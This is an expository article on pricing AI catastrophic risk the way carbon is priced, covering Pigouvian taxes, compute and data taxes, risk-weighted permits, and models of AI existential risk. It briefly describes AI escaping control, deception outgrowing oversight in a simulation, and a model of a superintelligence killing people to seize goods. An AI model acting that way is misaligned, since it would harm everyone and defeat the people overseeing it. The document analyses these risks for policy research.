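# AI risk as a carbon-like externality, and the limits of the comparison with climate change

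## How economists price carbon, and why AI writers borrowed the method

Some economists, lawyers and technology writers treat the danger from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) much as economists treat carbon dioxide, as a cost that a company imposes on everybody else without paying for it. The danger they mean is catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. The electricity that data centres use is a separate matter. Anyone who accepts the comparison can borrow from climate policy, which already has carbon taxes, tradable permits and official estimates of what a tonne of emissions costs the world. All of these are based on the economic idea of an externality.

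An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide on the activity. A factory owner who pays for coal and wages, but not for the asthma the factory causes her neighbours, makes more than she would if she had to pay for that too. Marginal external cost is the extra harm to others from one more unit of the activity. The textbook remedy is a tax per unit equal to that cost, called a Pigouvian tax after the English economist Arthur Pigou.

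Suppose the owner gains 100 − q from unit number q, and each unit costs the neighbours 40. With no tax, she stops at 100, where her gain falls to zero. Each unit after the sixtieth earns her less than 40, so it leaves her and the neighbours together worse off by q − 60. These losses rise from 0 to 40 over the last 40 units and add up to ½ × 40 × 40 = 800. A tax of 40 per unit reduces her gain to 60 − q, so she stops at 60, which prevents the loss of 800.

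The net gain is also larger at 60 units than at 100. At 100 units the owner gains 5,000 and the neighbours lose 4,000, a net gain of 1,000. At 60 units she gains 4,200 before tax and they lose 2,400, a net gain of 1,800. Some harm remains under the tax, because she still makes the 60 units that are worth more than the 40 of damage each one does. To set the tax, the government needs to know the damage per unit, but nothing about the owner's business. If her gain from the qth unit were 120 − q, the same tax would lead her to make 80 units, which would again be the right number. But if the government guessed the damage at 20 in the original example, she would make 80 units instead of 60, and the net gain would be 200 smaller.

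A government can also fix the quantity and let the market set the price. Under cap-and-trade it issues a set number of permits, each good for one unit, which firms may buy and sell. With 60 permits in the example, the price of a permit settles at 40, because that is what the sixtieth unit is worth. With several firms, trading can lower the cost of meeting the cap. If a power company can cut a tonne of emissions for $10, a cement maker can do it only for $50, and each must cut one, the cement maker can pay the power company to cut both. Total emissions stay at the cap, and the cuts cost $20 instead of $60. The European Union has run a carbon market of this kind since 2005. A tax and a cap have different effects when the government misjudges firms' gains. If the owner's gain had been 120 − q, a cap of 60 would have held output at 60 and raised the permit price to 60.

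### The social cost of carbon

In the example the 40 came free. For carbon dioxide somebody has to estimate it, and the estimate is the social cost of carbon: the money value of all the harm done by emitting one more tonne. Economists compute it with integrated assessment models, which link economic activity, emissions, warming and damage. The Institute for Policy Integrity, a think tank at New York University, begins its history of the estimates with one such model, DICE, by William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize in economics for the work. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) now splits the job into modules, which Cost of Carbon's *Technical Elements* describes. The calculation goes roughly like this:

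1. Project population, income and emissions as far as the year 2300. EPA used probability distributions from the research institute Resources for the Future, so there are many possible futures and not one.
2. Feed the emissions into a climate model to get temperature and sea level for each year. Then do it again with one more tonne emitted in, say, 2020.
3. Turn both climates into yearly damage in money, using a damage function, the assumed relation between warming and harm, whose shape economists dispute. Subtract one from the other. What remains is a long series of tiny yearly losses that the extra tonne caused.
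4. Discount each loss, that is, shrink it according to how far off it is. A loss n years away counts for its amount divided by (1 + r)ⁿ, where r is the discount rate.
5. Add up the discounted losses, and average over the possible futures.

The estimated cost of a tonne of carbon emissions depends heavily on the discount rate. A loss of $100 a century from now counts for about $13.80 today at a rate of 2%, $5.20 at 3%, and 12 cents at 7%, and a good part of the damage from a tonne lies that far ahead.

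US agencies took up the method after a federal appeals court ruled against the government in 2008 over vehicle fuel standards. In 2009 the Obama administration set up an interagency working group to give them a common figure. Agencies then used the figure in more than 150 regulatory actions, according to a Government Accountability Office count cited by the law blog Global ELR. The main official values below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), an EPA slide deck (2024), and the table in Cost of Carbon's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*.

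| Estimate | Value per tonne | Discount rate | Harm counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, working group | $50, emitted in 2030 (2007 dollars) | 2.5% | worldwide |
| 2019, EPA under Trump | $1 to $8 (2016 dollars) | 7% and 3% | United States only |
| 2021, working group | $51, emitted in 2020 | 3% | worldwide |
| 2021, working group | $89, emitted in 2030 (2020 dollars) | 2.5% | worldwide |
| 2023, EPA | $190, emitted in 2020 (2020 dollars) | 2% | worldwide |
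| 2023, EPA | $140, emitted in 2030 (2020 dollars) | 2.5% | worldwide |
| 2023, EPA | $230, emitted in 2030 (2020 dollars) | 2% | worldwide |

The commonly quoted comparison of $51 with $190 combines two changes, newer methods and a lower discount rate. For a tonne emitted in 2030, EPA's newer methods raised the value from $89 to $140 at a constant 2.5% discount rate, and lowering the rate to 2% raised the value further, to $230. The drop to single digits in 2019 also came more from the choice to count only harm inside the United States and to discount it at 3% or 7% than from new climate science.

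Most specialists who want such a number think $190 is too low. Cropper, a reviewer in EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023), thought the new report was a huge advance on earlier ones, but the estimates still leave out many kinds of damage. *Heat stress adds $41 per ton to the estimated cost of carbon* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a *Nature Climate Change* study that estimates the cost of one omission, the output that workers lose to heat. The estimate is $41 for a tonne emitted in 2025, about a fifth of EPA's $210 figure for that year.

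In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. That May, Clark (2025), the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* that the cases requiring them to put a money value on emissions would be "few to none". He cited eight sources of uncertainty as the reason, including the choice of discount rate and whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, although climate scientists have long agreed that they are.

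EPA's repeal of its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles in February 2026 shows the effect of leaving the number out. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), the agency projected 8,300 million tonnes of extra emissions by 2055 and put no price on the harm from them. Its four scenarios ranged from a net cost of $180 billion to a net benefit of $920 billion. At $190 a tonne, the missing harm is about $1.6 trillion. That estimate is crude, since it ignores when the emissions happen, but including it would give all four scenarios a net cost. EPA also finished repealing its carbon limits for power plants in September 2026, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, has sued, according to *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet*, by its staff members Hankins, Doniger and Levin (2026).

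One economist who worked on the Biden-era estimates regrets those repeals but does not miss the social cost of carbon itself. The economist's paper for the Center on Global Energy Policy, *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone*, argues that nobody can meaningfully predict what today's emissions will do to societies centuries from now, and that the models can produce almost any figure depending on which reasonable assumptions they use. The economist does not conclude that the harm is small. Governments work against nuclear proliferation without putting a price on nuclear war, and the European Union justifies strict climate rules without a money value for the damage. In 2009, Britain replaced this kind of estimate with carbon values based on its emissions targets.

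### From carbon to AI

People compared AI to climate change before they made the economic argument. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, traces the comparison to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who first drew wide attention to the risks of AI systems more capable than people. The parallels in her essay are mostly between the two debates. Both camps fear a point of no return, both have their prophets of doom, and in both, she suspects, political will is scarcer than technical fixes. These parallels don't justify a tax or a permit, but the argument from externalities does, or at least opens the way to one.

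The economist James Miller, who wrote a free-market textbook, compares AI risk with pollution in his essay *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* (2024). He begins with a noisy bakery, whose few neighbours probably know the baker and can strike a bargain without government help, perhaps for free bread. He then makes the problem harder one step at a time. If the bakery pollutes a whole city's air, bargaining with each resident is hopeless, but a city government can measure the air and set rules, which has mostly worked in rich countries. If the pollution spreads over the globe, no single government is enough, and international decisions come slowly. Miller places climate change here, along with the carbon tax that economists favour. If the benefits arrive now and the harm much later, politicians have little reason to act before the next election. His last and hardest case is AI, where people also disagree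 about whether it is harmful at all, nobody knows when the harm will come, and the people in charge do not understand how the technology works.

The profit from a more capable system goes largely to the company that builds it, while a catastrophe would fall on everyone. Miller adds that competition discourages restraint. A company that slows down expects a rival to overtake it, and an engineer who resigns expects the company to hire a replacement, so all of them could see the danger, and even be willing to give up some wealth to reduce it, yet still carry on. He argues that people who already believe smarter-than-human AI could well be fatal should distrust markets here, even if they trust them everywhere else. Instead of a tax, he suggests letting AI companies collude to slow down, which antitrust law normally forbids, though he admits that this could leave them dangerously powerful.

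Self-interest is not enough to restrain the head of an AI company, even though he would die in the catastrophe along with everyone else and, unlike the engineer, can steer the whole firm. One reason is that a thousand owners and managers in a world of eight billion bear one part in eight million of a harm that falls evenly, but keep a far larger share of the profit, so a gamble that is terrible for the world can look good to them. The other reason is the race between companies, which weakens the comparison with a factory. When the factory owner makes one unit fewer, her neighbours are better off by 40 whatever other factories do, but when one AI company holds back and a rival takes its place, the world may be no safer.

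In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Weil (2024) argues more bluntly that companies that train and deploy the most capable systems create risks they do not bear, such as helping terrorists build a biological weapon. The standard answer, he says, is to make the companies bear the cost. He concedes that an arms race may not fit this picture fully. He would rely on courts where a climate economist would use a tax, for a reason related to what is peculiar about carbon.

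### Four conditions that make carbon suit a price

Many harmful things are externalities, but governments tax few of them by the unit. Carbon dioxide suits a per-unit tax because it meets four conditions.

Carbon dioxide can be counted in tonnes, and every tonne does the same harm. In its 2009 finding, EPA described greenhouse gases as "well-mixed", meaning that they spread through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from a lorry in Ohio warms the planet as much as a tonne from a cement works in India. Analysts can also convert methane and other gases into an equivalent weight of carbon dioxide, and EPA calculated that American motor vehicles produced about 4% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2005. One price can therefore apply to everybody, and permits can be traded without changing the damage. Weil adds that tracing a particular flood to a particular chimney is nearly impossible,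 but the contribution of one more tonne to the overall risk is fairly clear.

The harm also rises steadily with the quantity, with each extra tonne doing about as much damage as the one before. EPA's values rise gradually, from $190 for a tonne emitted in 2020 to $230 in 2030 and $310 in 2050, so a government could announce a tax decades ahead. Climate scientists warn of tipping points, but they also find harm short of them. Johan Rockström, director of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, is quoted in Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher* as saying that past 1.5°C of warming every extra tenth of a degree makes the risks more severe. If a substance instead did nothing up to some unknown amount and then killed everyone, the damage from the next unit would be either zero or total, and no one could set a sensible tax.

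A government that sets its carbon price too low has time to correct it, because the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air changes slowly. Carbon dioxide is what economists call a stock pollutant. *What economists just don't get about climate change* (Kaufman, 2026) explains that much of it stays in the air for centuries, and that the accumulated total determines how hot the planet gets. A single year's emissions raise the concentration by less than 1%. The United States nearly quadrupled its official carbon price estimate between 2021 and 2023, and the concentration hardly changed in that time. However, raising the price later does nothing about the carbon dioxide already in the air.

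People can also get the benefits by other means. They want light, heat and transport, not carbon dioxide itself, and *Coming soon*, from the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund, describes an array of low- and zero-emission ways for power companies to supply electricity. If the factory owner in the example can switch to a clean process that costs 10 more per unit, a tax of 40 leads her to do so. She then makes 90 units, harms nobody and pays no tax, and the net gain is 4,050. Without the clean process, the same tax gave a net gain of 1,800, and it spared the neighbours 1,600 of harm only because she gave up 40 units that were worth 800 to her.

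## The case for taxing or capping AI training as carbon is taxed or capped

Before a government can tax AI the way it taxes carbon, it has to decide what to count. Writers have suggested the data used to train a model, the computation, the chips that perform it, and the revenue the model earns. Some want a tax, and others want a cap with tradable permits. They also differ on whether the purpose is to slow AI down, make developers take more care, or raise money.

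### Taxes on data and on misalignment

Sammet and Wale wrote their proposal in 2023 for a hackathon on slowing progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. They would tax training, the stage in which a developer runs large amounts of data through a model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A flat charge per byte of data would be too crude. It would fall heavily on a researcher who counts the commonest English words on the internet, and she endangers nobody. So they multiply the data by the size of the model. In its simplest form the tax is:

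tax = k × (number of parameters) × (bytes of new training data)

The government sets the rate k, which can differ between text, images and other kinds of data. Developers below a certain size pay nothing.

Their worked example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model that led to ChatGPT. They assume 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of training text, which multiply to about 7.9 × 10²⁴ parameter-bytes. For the tax to raise $1 billion, k must be about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ dollars. They estimate that this tax would be 200 times the cost of the training run. At the same rate, the tax on a small model that detects skin cancer in photographs would be very low.

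The 45-terabyte figure for GPT-3's training data is almost certainly wrong. It comes from a blog post and is probably the size of the raw web text that OpenAI collected before filtering. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) puts the training data at about 240 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. A token of English takes up roughly four bytes, so the data comes to about one terabyte. At the same rate k, the tax falls from $1 billion, or 200 times the cost of the training run, to about $21 million, or four times the cost. The government would have to raise the rate about 47-fold to collect $1 billion.

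A tax on a model's parameters times its training data would need a rule for measuring the data. The tax office could count the text a developer collected, the text it kept, or the text the model processed in training, including repeats. A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. A tax on parameters times data is therefore close to a tax on computing work, or compute, which most of the later proposals count directly.

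Sammet and Wale call their charge a Pigouvian tax and cite carbon taxes as the precedent. But the factory owner's tax of 40 matched the damage from each unit, while their $1 billion tax on GPT-3 isn't based on damage. They chose that figure to show that a tax could be ruinous for a large language model and trivial for a small medical one. Such a tax might still slow AGI down, but nobody could claim that the training runs that went ahead despite it were the ones worth having.

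The proposal has a good reason for keeping the tax proportional to model size instead of making it climb steeply. Suppose the government believes that AGI takes a certain number of parameters and sets the fee at that size to a trillion dollars, which nobody can pay. Then somebody finds a way to build it with half as many. Under a proportional tax, the fee drops to $500 billion, which is still out of reach. Under a steeply rising tax, it might drop to $1 million, which would no longer stop anybody.

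*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) proposes taxing the finished AI system instead of what went into it. The tax is T = R × M, where R is the revenue the system earns and M is a misalignment score from 0 to 1, which measures how much the system pushes the world away from the future people want. A company with $10 billion in revenue and a score of 0.2 would pay $2 billion. Because the tax falls on revenue and not on profit, that score would make a company with a 15% profit margin lose money. The main aim is to make misaligned systems unprofitable, and how the money is used is secondary.

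Revenue is a proxy for how much the system affects the world. It is a poor one when a company keeps a powerful system for its own use, because the company earns no direct revenue from the system and would owe nothing. Finding M is even harder. Konya and colleagues would ask people worldwide which futures they want, use a language model to predict the effects of the AI system's actions, and then have a language model compare the two. They accept that the score is only as good as the predictions. The predictions are likely to be least accurate for the rare and unprecedented events that make up catastrophic risk.

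They also recognise that the formula fails in the extreme case. In a footnote they write that the harm from a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, may tend towards infinity, and that nobody knows what an infinite tax would look like. They limit the proposal to less capable systems. As an alternative to the tax, they offer a licence, which would make releasing a badly misaligned system a crime instead of a financial loss.

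### Caps and permits

The permit schemes borrow from the European Union's carbon market. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) recounts how the EU issued too many permits after the 2005 launch, the price crashed, and critics declared the experiment dead. Regulators then tightened the cap, and the emissions that the scheme covers have since fallen by roughly 47%. The factory example shows why the price crashed. Its owner would stop at 100 units anyway, so a government that issues 110 permits changes nothing, and a permit is worth nothing. The recession after 2008 and subsidies for wind and solar power also contributed to the later fall in emissions. Still, for people who want to copy the scheme, the most important part of its history is that it survived a bad start.

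In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) apply cap-and-trade to inference, the work a model does when it answers its users. They exclude training because they think capping it would be harsh and would hold back research. They mainly want AI companies to use less electricity and emit less carbon dioxide, and universities and small firms to be able to compete. Catastrophe is a lesser concern, though they add that a handful of companies in sole control of AGI would be dangerous.

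The permits, called AI Allowances, are free at first. Each company's allocation is the amount of computing it does multiplied by a benchmark for how much power each unit of computing should take. Suppose two companies each do 100 units of computing and the benchmark is one unit of power per unit of computing. Both get 100 allowances. The more efficient company needs only 80 and sells 20, while the other needs 120 and has to buy 20.

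Bornstein and Bedi offer a proof that the scheme reduces computing. In their model, a company weighs the cost of computing against its AI's errors, which shrink as it computes more. With one simple choice of numbers, its best amount of computing is 10 units. If a permit then costs as much as the computing, the best amount drops to about 7.1, however many permits the company got free, because it could have sold any permit it uses. But the proof treats a company's allowance as fixed, while under their rule for handing out allowances it grows with the company's own computing. If the efficient company doubles its work, its allowance eventually doubles too, and it has 40 permits to sell instead of 20. The scheme rewards using less power per operation but hardly limits the number of operations.

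Christoph proposes capping training itself and the risk that goes with it. Writing for the World Economic Forum in February 2026, a month after Bornstein and Bedi, he argues that compute is an even better metric than carbon because cloud companies already meter and bill it by the hour. A regulator would use compute thresholds and other signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes. It would then cap the total compute for those runs over a period and issue tradable permits in units of compute. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, so that a run would require fewer permits if the developer's safeguards were strong and more if they were weak. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the scheme, with the aim of making it cheaper to comply than to cheat.

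Suppose one permit covers 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure compute, and costs $1 million. Two developers each plan a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Before the multiplier is applied, each run requires 100 permits.

| | Multiplier | Permits needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A, strong safeguards | 0.5 | 50 | $50 million |
| Developer B, weak safeguards | 2 | 200 | $200 million |
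| Developer B after spending $60 million on safeguards | 1 | 100 | $100 million |

B improves its safeguards because doing so leaves it $40 million better off. But if a permit costs only $500,000, the improvement saves B $50 million and costs $60 million, so B doesn't make it. The strength of the multiplier's incentive therefore depends on the permit price. If too many permits were in circulation, as in the early years of Europe's carbon market, even a very careless developer would pay almost nothing extra.

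The example also shows a difficulty that Christoph does not discuss. Suppose the regulator issues 250 permits, enough for both runs at the start. Once B has improved, the two developers need only 150 between them. A can buy the spare 100 and, with its multiplier of 0.5, triple the size of its run. Total compute then doubles under an unchanged cap. If A's multiplier is right, and each of its operations carries half the ordinary danger, the cap still limits total risk as intended. If the evaluators were too generous, a good test result has let A train a much bigger model than its risk justified.

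He acknowledges that compute is not the same as harm, and he treats permits as one layer among others, such as evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses. He also notes that the regulator has to define a high-stakes run, stop developers from splitting up their work to stay under the threshold, and keep monitoring from becoming government surveillance of private research. He answers that bank regulators, who make banks hold more capital against riskier loans, face the same problems, and he concludes that imperfect pricing is better than none. The bank rules only partly support his case, however, because before 2008 many banks bought large amounts of mortgage securities that carried low risk weights but turned out to be unsafe.

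The broadest permit scheme is part of *AI 2040*, a long scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI. The scenario, called Plan A, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Countries agree to keep AI-driven industry inside special economic zones and to cap the total production of robots and compute. They auction permits to build either one, and the permit owners can trade them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes the passage on permits.

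The cap slows growth but does not stop it. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast interview on the plan, report that the cap allows one doubling a year and that in the scenario the economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33. The cap does not cover ordinary consumer chips at first. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that if consumer chip production headed for about twice today's level, the options under Plan A would include capping those chips too, redesigning them so that nobody could train AI on them, or both.

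Permits have a smaller role in Plan A than in carbon policy. Governments set the total by treaty, for safety reasons, and the market only decides which companies get to build. Growiec and colleagues think the plan would be harder to evade than a tax, because companies buy the permits before they build anything. But their survey is about income inequality and assumes that AI does not take control of the economy from people, so their approval is not evidence that the cap would make that less likely.

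### What the money is for

The proposals send the money to very different places.

| Proposal | Charge falls on | Who pays | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sammet and Wale | parameters times training data | anyone who trains a large model | basic income and retraining, AI safety research, poorer countries |
| Konya and colleagues | revenue times misalignment score | companies with misaligned systems | none in particular |
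| Bornstein and Bedi | power for running models, beyond a free allowance | less efficient companies | goes to more efficient companies |
| Christoph | risk-weighted compute for high-stakes training | developers of those models | audits, testing and safety work in countries that lack them |
| AI Futures Project | building compute and robots | the companies that build them | an equal "Citizen's Dividend" |

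Faivre and Cen give three reasons for taxing AI: to discourage harmful activity, to share its costs and gains more fairly, and to pay for regulators. The first aim can conflict with the other two. At a tax of 40 per unit, the factory owner makes 60 units and the government collects 2,400. At a tax of 100, she makes none and it collects nothing. Sammet and Wale want to stop most large training runs and also fund a basic income, but the more runs their tax stops, the less basic income it can fund. Christoph's auctions can raise money more dependably, because a cap leaves a fixed number of permits to sell and the scheme assumes developers will keep training.

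The practical argument for a tax is stronger than the argument from carbon. Governments already know how to assess and audit taxes, and companies know how to pay them, whereas many other AI rules need testing methods and inspectors that barely exist. The US Senate can also pass tax bills by a simple majority, while most other laws need 60 votes. Faivre and Cen list catastrophic risk among the harms that AI companies pass on to others, but their two opening cases are about the electricity and water that data centres use and the artists whose work companies train on. Those harms are easier to measure and to trace to a payer than the risk of a catastrophe. The first American tax aimed directly at data centres, which Virginia lawmakers approved, also falls on electricity.

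### Does dearer computing make developers safer?

A carbon tax reduces harm because a company that emits less does less damage. With AI, a higher price for compute could also lead a developer to spend less on safety, which takes compute too. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a mathematical model to find when a higher compute price reduces harm.

Each developer in the model buys compute at a set price and splits it between performance and safety. Better performance raises its chance of winning the race, and more safety lowers the chance of a disaster. The winner gets a prize, but only if there is no disaster. If there is one, nobody gets the prize and everybody bears a cost. The two things that compute buys are:

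performance: p = B × (compute spent on performance)^β

safety: s = A × (compute spent on safety)^α × p^(−θ)

The variable s is the odds that the developer causes no disaster, so s = 3 means three to one, or a 75% chance. A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β determine how quickly safety and performance improve with compute. The important parameter is θ, which measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable.

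Jensen and colleagues looked for the equilibrium, where no developer would gain by changing its plan alone. For identical developers, they found that a higher price for compute makes a disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, and more likely if θ is smaller. This is because multiplying both of a developer's compute budgets by c changes its safety odds by a factor of c^(α − θβ). When θ is greater than α/β, the exponent is negative, so cutting both budgets by the same proportion makes the system safer.

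If α and β are both 0.5, as in the paper's main illustration, and a tax leads a developer with a 75% chance of safety to halve both budgets, the effect depends on θ. If θ is 2, the exponent is −0.5, the odds rise from 3 to about 4.2, and the chance of safety rises to 81%. If θ is 0.5, the exponent is 0.25, the odds fall to about 2.5, and the chance of safety drops to 72%. Writers who expect smarter systems to be much harder to control are in effect assuming a high θ, and on that assumption the model supports them. However, nobody has measured θ for systems near AGI, and the paper cites a finding that chatbots' helpfulness and harmlessness improve with model size at similar rates as a sign that cheaper compute could sometimes be the safer choice.

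The model leaves out the two effects the data tax is meant to have. Every developer stays in the race whatever compute costs, so a tax cannot drive anyone out. The race lasts only one round, so a tax cannot give safety research time to catch up. A tax large enough to do either could reduce risk even with a low θ. Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer at many settings and reported the patterns that held throughout, so their findings are not proofs.

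Charging developers different prices, as Christoph's multiplier does, can make a disaster more likely. In the model, cutting the price for one developer often has this effect at first, because the rival skimps on safety to keep up. Only a very large discount reliably reduces the risk, because it puts the favoured developer so far ahead that it can stop worrying about the race. Helping the more careful of two developers can also raise the risk if it is only somewhat more careful than the other. But the discounts in these tests had no conditions, whereas Christoph's developers have to improve their safeguards to get one, and a rival that skimped would see its own multiplier rise. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's plain-language summary of the paper, calls price changes alone not especially promising and says that a discount for passing a safety audit is probably much better.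 Of the schemes above, the risk-weighted permits come closest to that, although the paper did not model the audits.

### When would a dangerous system pay?

Brian Slesinsky proposed another tax, a small charge on every request that a program sends to a language model over the internet, to discourage people from leaving models to run in a loop without supervision. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* that if a dangerous system started sending requests to itself, nobody would block them until the tax was paid, and the harm might be done before anyone noticed the missing payment. That objection applies beyond this proposal. The tax would also miss models that people run on their own computers and systems that have already escaped human control. And it would push companies towards the most powerful model available, since one long request to a big model would be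 taxed less than many short requests to a small one.

The objection is strongest against a tax on use, so Mowshowitz would tax training instead, with a charge that rises faster than the size of the run. There are far fewer large training runs than requests, so a government can monitor them more easily. Officials can also check whether anyone paid the tax on a suspicious model they find in use. The steeply rising charge would spare small models more than a proportional one would, but it faces the difficulty Sammet and Wale raised. If developers learn to build a dangerous system at half the size, they may pay very little tax on it.

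Moving the tax to training solves the timing problem only if the developer has to pay before the run begins. Sammet and Wale would have researchers keep a written risk analysis for each project, including the planned model size and amount of data, and keep usage logs from their chips for at least a year. Officials would check these records during inspections, so they might well discover an untaxed run after it had finished. Christoph's random audits have the same weakness, and he says they are not meant to police every run in real time. Penalties after the fact work on a company that expects to be around to pay them, but they would do little to stop one from gambling on a system it could not control. The misalignment tax of Konya and colleagues comes later still, since a system owes nothing until it earns revenue. Plan A gets the order right by putting the permit before the hardware, but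 it relies on a system of monitored industrial zones that no country has agreed to.

### Splitting up training, or moving it abroad

If training below a threshold is untaxed, a developer can avoid the tax by splitting one large run into many small ones. Sammet and Wale would therefore require each model to carry a record of the data it was trained on, so that further training of an existing model counts as part of the same run. Above the threshold, their tax is proportional, so a developer who trains on 45 terabytes in three stages of 15 owes the same as one who does it all at once. To prevent developers from changing one parameter of a finished model and calling it new, they would count a model as new only if its parameters started out at random or all at the same value.

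A developer could also split the model instead of the data. Because the tax multiplies parameters by bytes of training data, ten models with a tenth of the parameters, each trained on a tenth of the data, would each owe a hundredth of the full tax, or a tenth in total. When a commenter on the proposal suggested training components separately and then combining them, someone questioned whether this could produce AGI, since a model probably has to be large during training to learn very complex things. They asked for evidence that the method works at scale, and nobody in the discussion supplied any. For now there is a technical obstacle to splitting, but the government would have to rely on it because the tax rules would not prevent splitting.

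Plan A is much less exposed to splitting because it caps the hardware. The ten small models still need chips, and building new chips requires a permit, except for consumer chips, which the cap leaves out at first. A permit for each FLOP, with no threshold, would have a similar effect, since ten small runs use no less compute than one large run that does the same work. But it would also cover every university laboratory and start-up that trains a modest model, which is why the proposals have thresholds.

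Moving abroad is harder to prevent. Climate policy has the same problem, which economists call carbon leakage, where a steel company closes its plant in a country with a carbon price and makes its steel in one without. The commenter who suggested training components separately also pointed out that a developer could rent computers in a permissive country, and that global carbon taxes have never caught on. Mowshowitz expects tax havens to have an extreme advantage if tax becomes the main cost of AI, because developers gain more by leaving when the tax is higher. At Sammet and Wale's original rate, the tax is 200 times the cost of the run, so almost any move would save money. A model trained overseas also poses the same catastrophic risk to the country the developer left as one trained at home, and that country has lost its chance to inspect it.

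Bornstein and Bedi take their remedy from the carbon markets, many of which give companies much of their allowance free so that they have less reason to leave. A free permit still discourages waste, because a company that uses it gives up the chance to sell it. But a government that gives permits away raises no money from them, and Christoph is counting on auctions to pay for audits in poorer countries. He hopes that groups of countries will recognise each other's audits, which would make it easier for a responsible developer to stay in the scheme than to leave.

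Compute may also be easier to monitor than carbon. A later comment on the data tax argued that a few large data centres are simpler to watch than the world's chimneys and exhaust pipes. Mowshowitz suggests asking whether anyone has paid tax on a model in use. This would let a country charge for models trained elsewhere when companies sell them to its citizens, much as a government can charge for the carbon emitted in making imported steel. A company that trained a model abroad and never sold it would escape that charge. Growiec and colleagues note that capital moves across borders far more easily than workers do, and that taxes on it often need international cooperation. Sammet and Wale would have the rate set by an international body modelled on the one that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Mowshowitz doubts that China would accept a prohibitive tax if it is unwilling to slow its AI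 development at all. Plan A's only answer to that doubt is to recommend that the American and Chinese governments agree on the cap first.

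## The case for estimating the cost of AI risk as the cost of carbon is estimated

Governments that price carbon can cite an estimate of what a tonne costs the world. The AI taxes and permits described so far are not based on any such estimate. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained that people who fear AI had not taken even the first step towards one, which is to build a model. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, a forum post, quotes his remarks on the podcast EconTalk. Cowen said that anyone worried about climate change or COVID can look at many models, judge them and check them against data, but that after 20 years of serious discussion of extinction caused by AI, "there isn't a single model done".

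Cowen was overlooking a model that his own blog, Marginal Revolution, had publicized. Its 2019 post *Existential risk and growth* included the abstract of a mathematical paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse with no recovery. The paper lists AI among the dangers. But Aschenbrenner modelled how fast an economy grows and how much it spends on safety, while Cowen wanted a model of how AI would end the world.

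### Answers to Cowen

In the replies to *Tyler Cowen's challenge* on the forum LessWrong, some people thought Cowen was asking for the impossible. One commenter imagined somebody trying, ten million years ago, to build a testable model of the threat that the descendants of chimpanzees posed to the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents and a sloth would have won a fight, so the modeler would have had no trend to extrapolate, only a speculative story about the invention of weapons. Another commenter built a small simulation in which AI systems at first get better at doing what people intend, then rapidly get worse once their skill at deception outgrows human oversight. By that commenter's account, Cowen agreed that the simulation was cool but not actual evidence.

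*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents a much fuller model, built in the visual modelling program Analytica. It follows a 2022 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who broke the danger into six steps. The first is that someone can build AI systems that plan ahead and understand their strategic position, and the last is that people fail to stop such systems from taking over for good. The user enters a probability for each step, assuming that the earlier ones have happened, and the program multiplies them. Entering 50% for every step gives a risk of 1.6%, and entering 70% gives 12%.

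The AI safety researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave answers that imply a median risk of 9.15%. They disagreed so much that the modellers fitted a probability distribution to their estimates. On that curve, about one expert in ten puts the risk above 17%, and one in twenty above 27%. The modellers doubt that anyone could credibly base an expected value on an average of such opinions, and a social cost of AI would have to be an expected value of that kind.

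*A basic economics-style model of AI existential risk* answers Cowen, an economist, with an economic model. It uses the standard model of a market, in which consumers begin with some goods and trade at prices that balance supply and demand, but makes one consumer a superintelligent AI that can kill everybody else and take their goods before trading opens. The post sketches a proof that there is always an equilibrium in which the AI does this, and that no other equilibrium leaves it better off. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, since the AI would otherwise have to trade for goods it could take for free, and the writer admits that adding the option feels "almost like cheating". A commenter pointed out that the people in the model produce nothing, so the AI loses nothing by killing them. The writer also admits that the model doesn't cover whether an AI could kill everyone, which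 many sceptics doubt.

These answers meet half of Cowen's demand. They state their assumptions explicitly, so critics can challenge each one, but the only data to test them against is expert opinion. Using them to set a tax raises a further problem, which Cowen did not mention. Neither the Analytica model nor the market model includes the quantity of AI, so neither can estimate how much one more training run adds to the risk.

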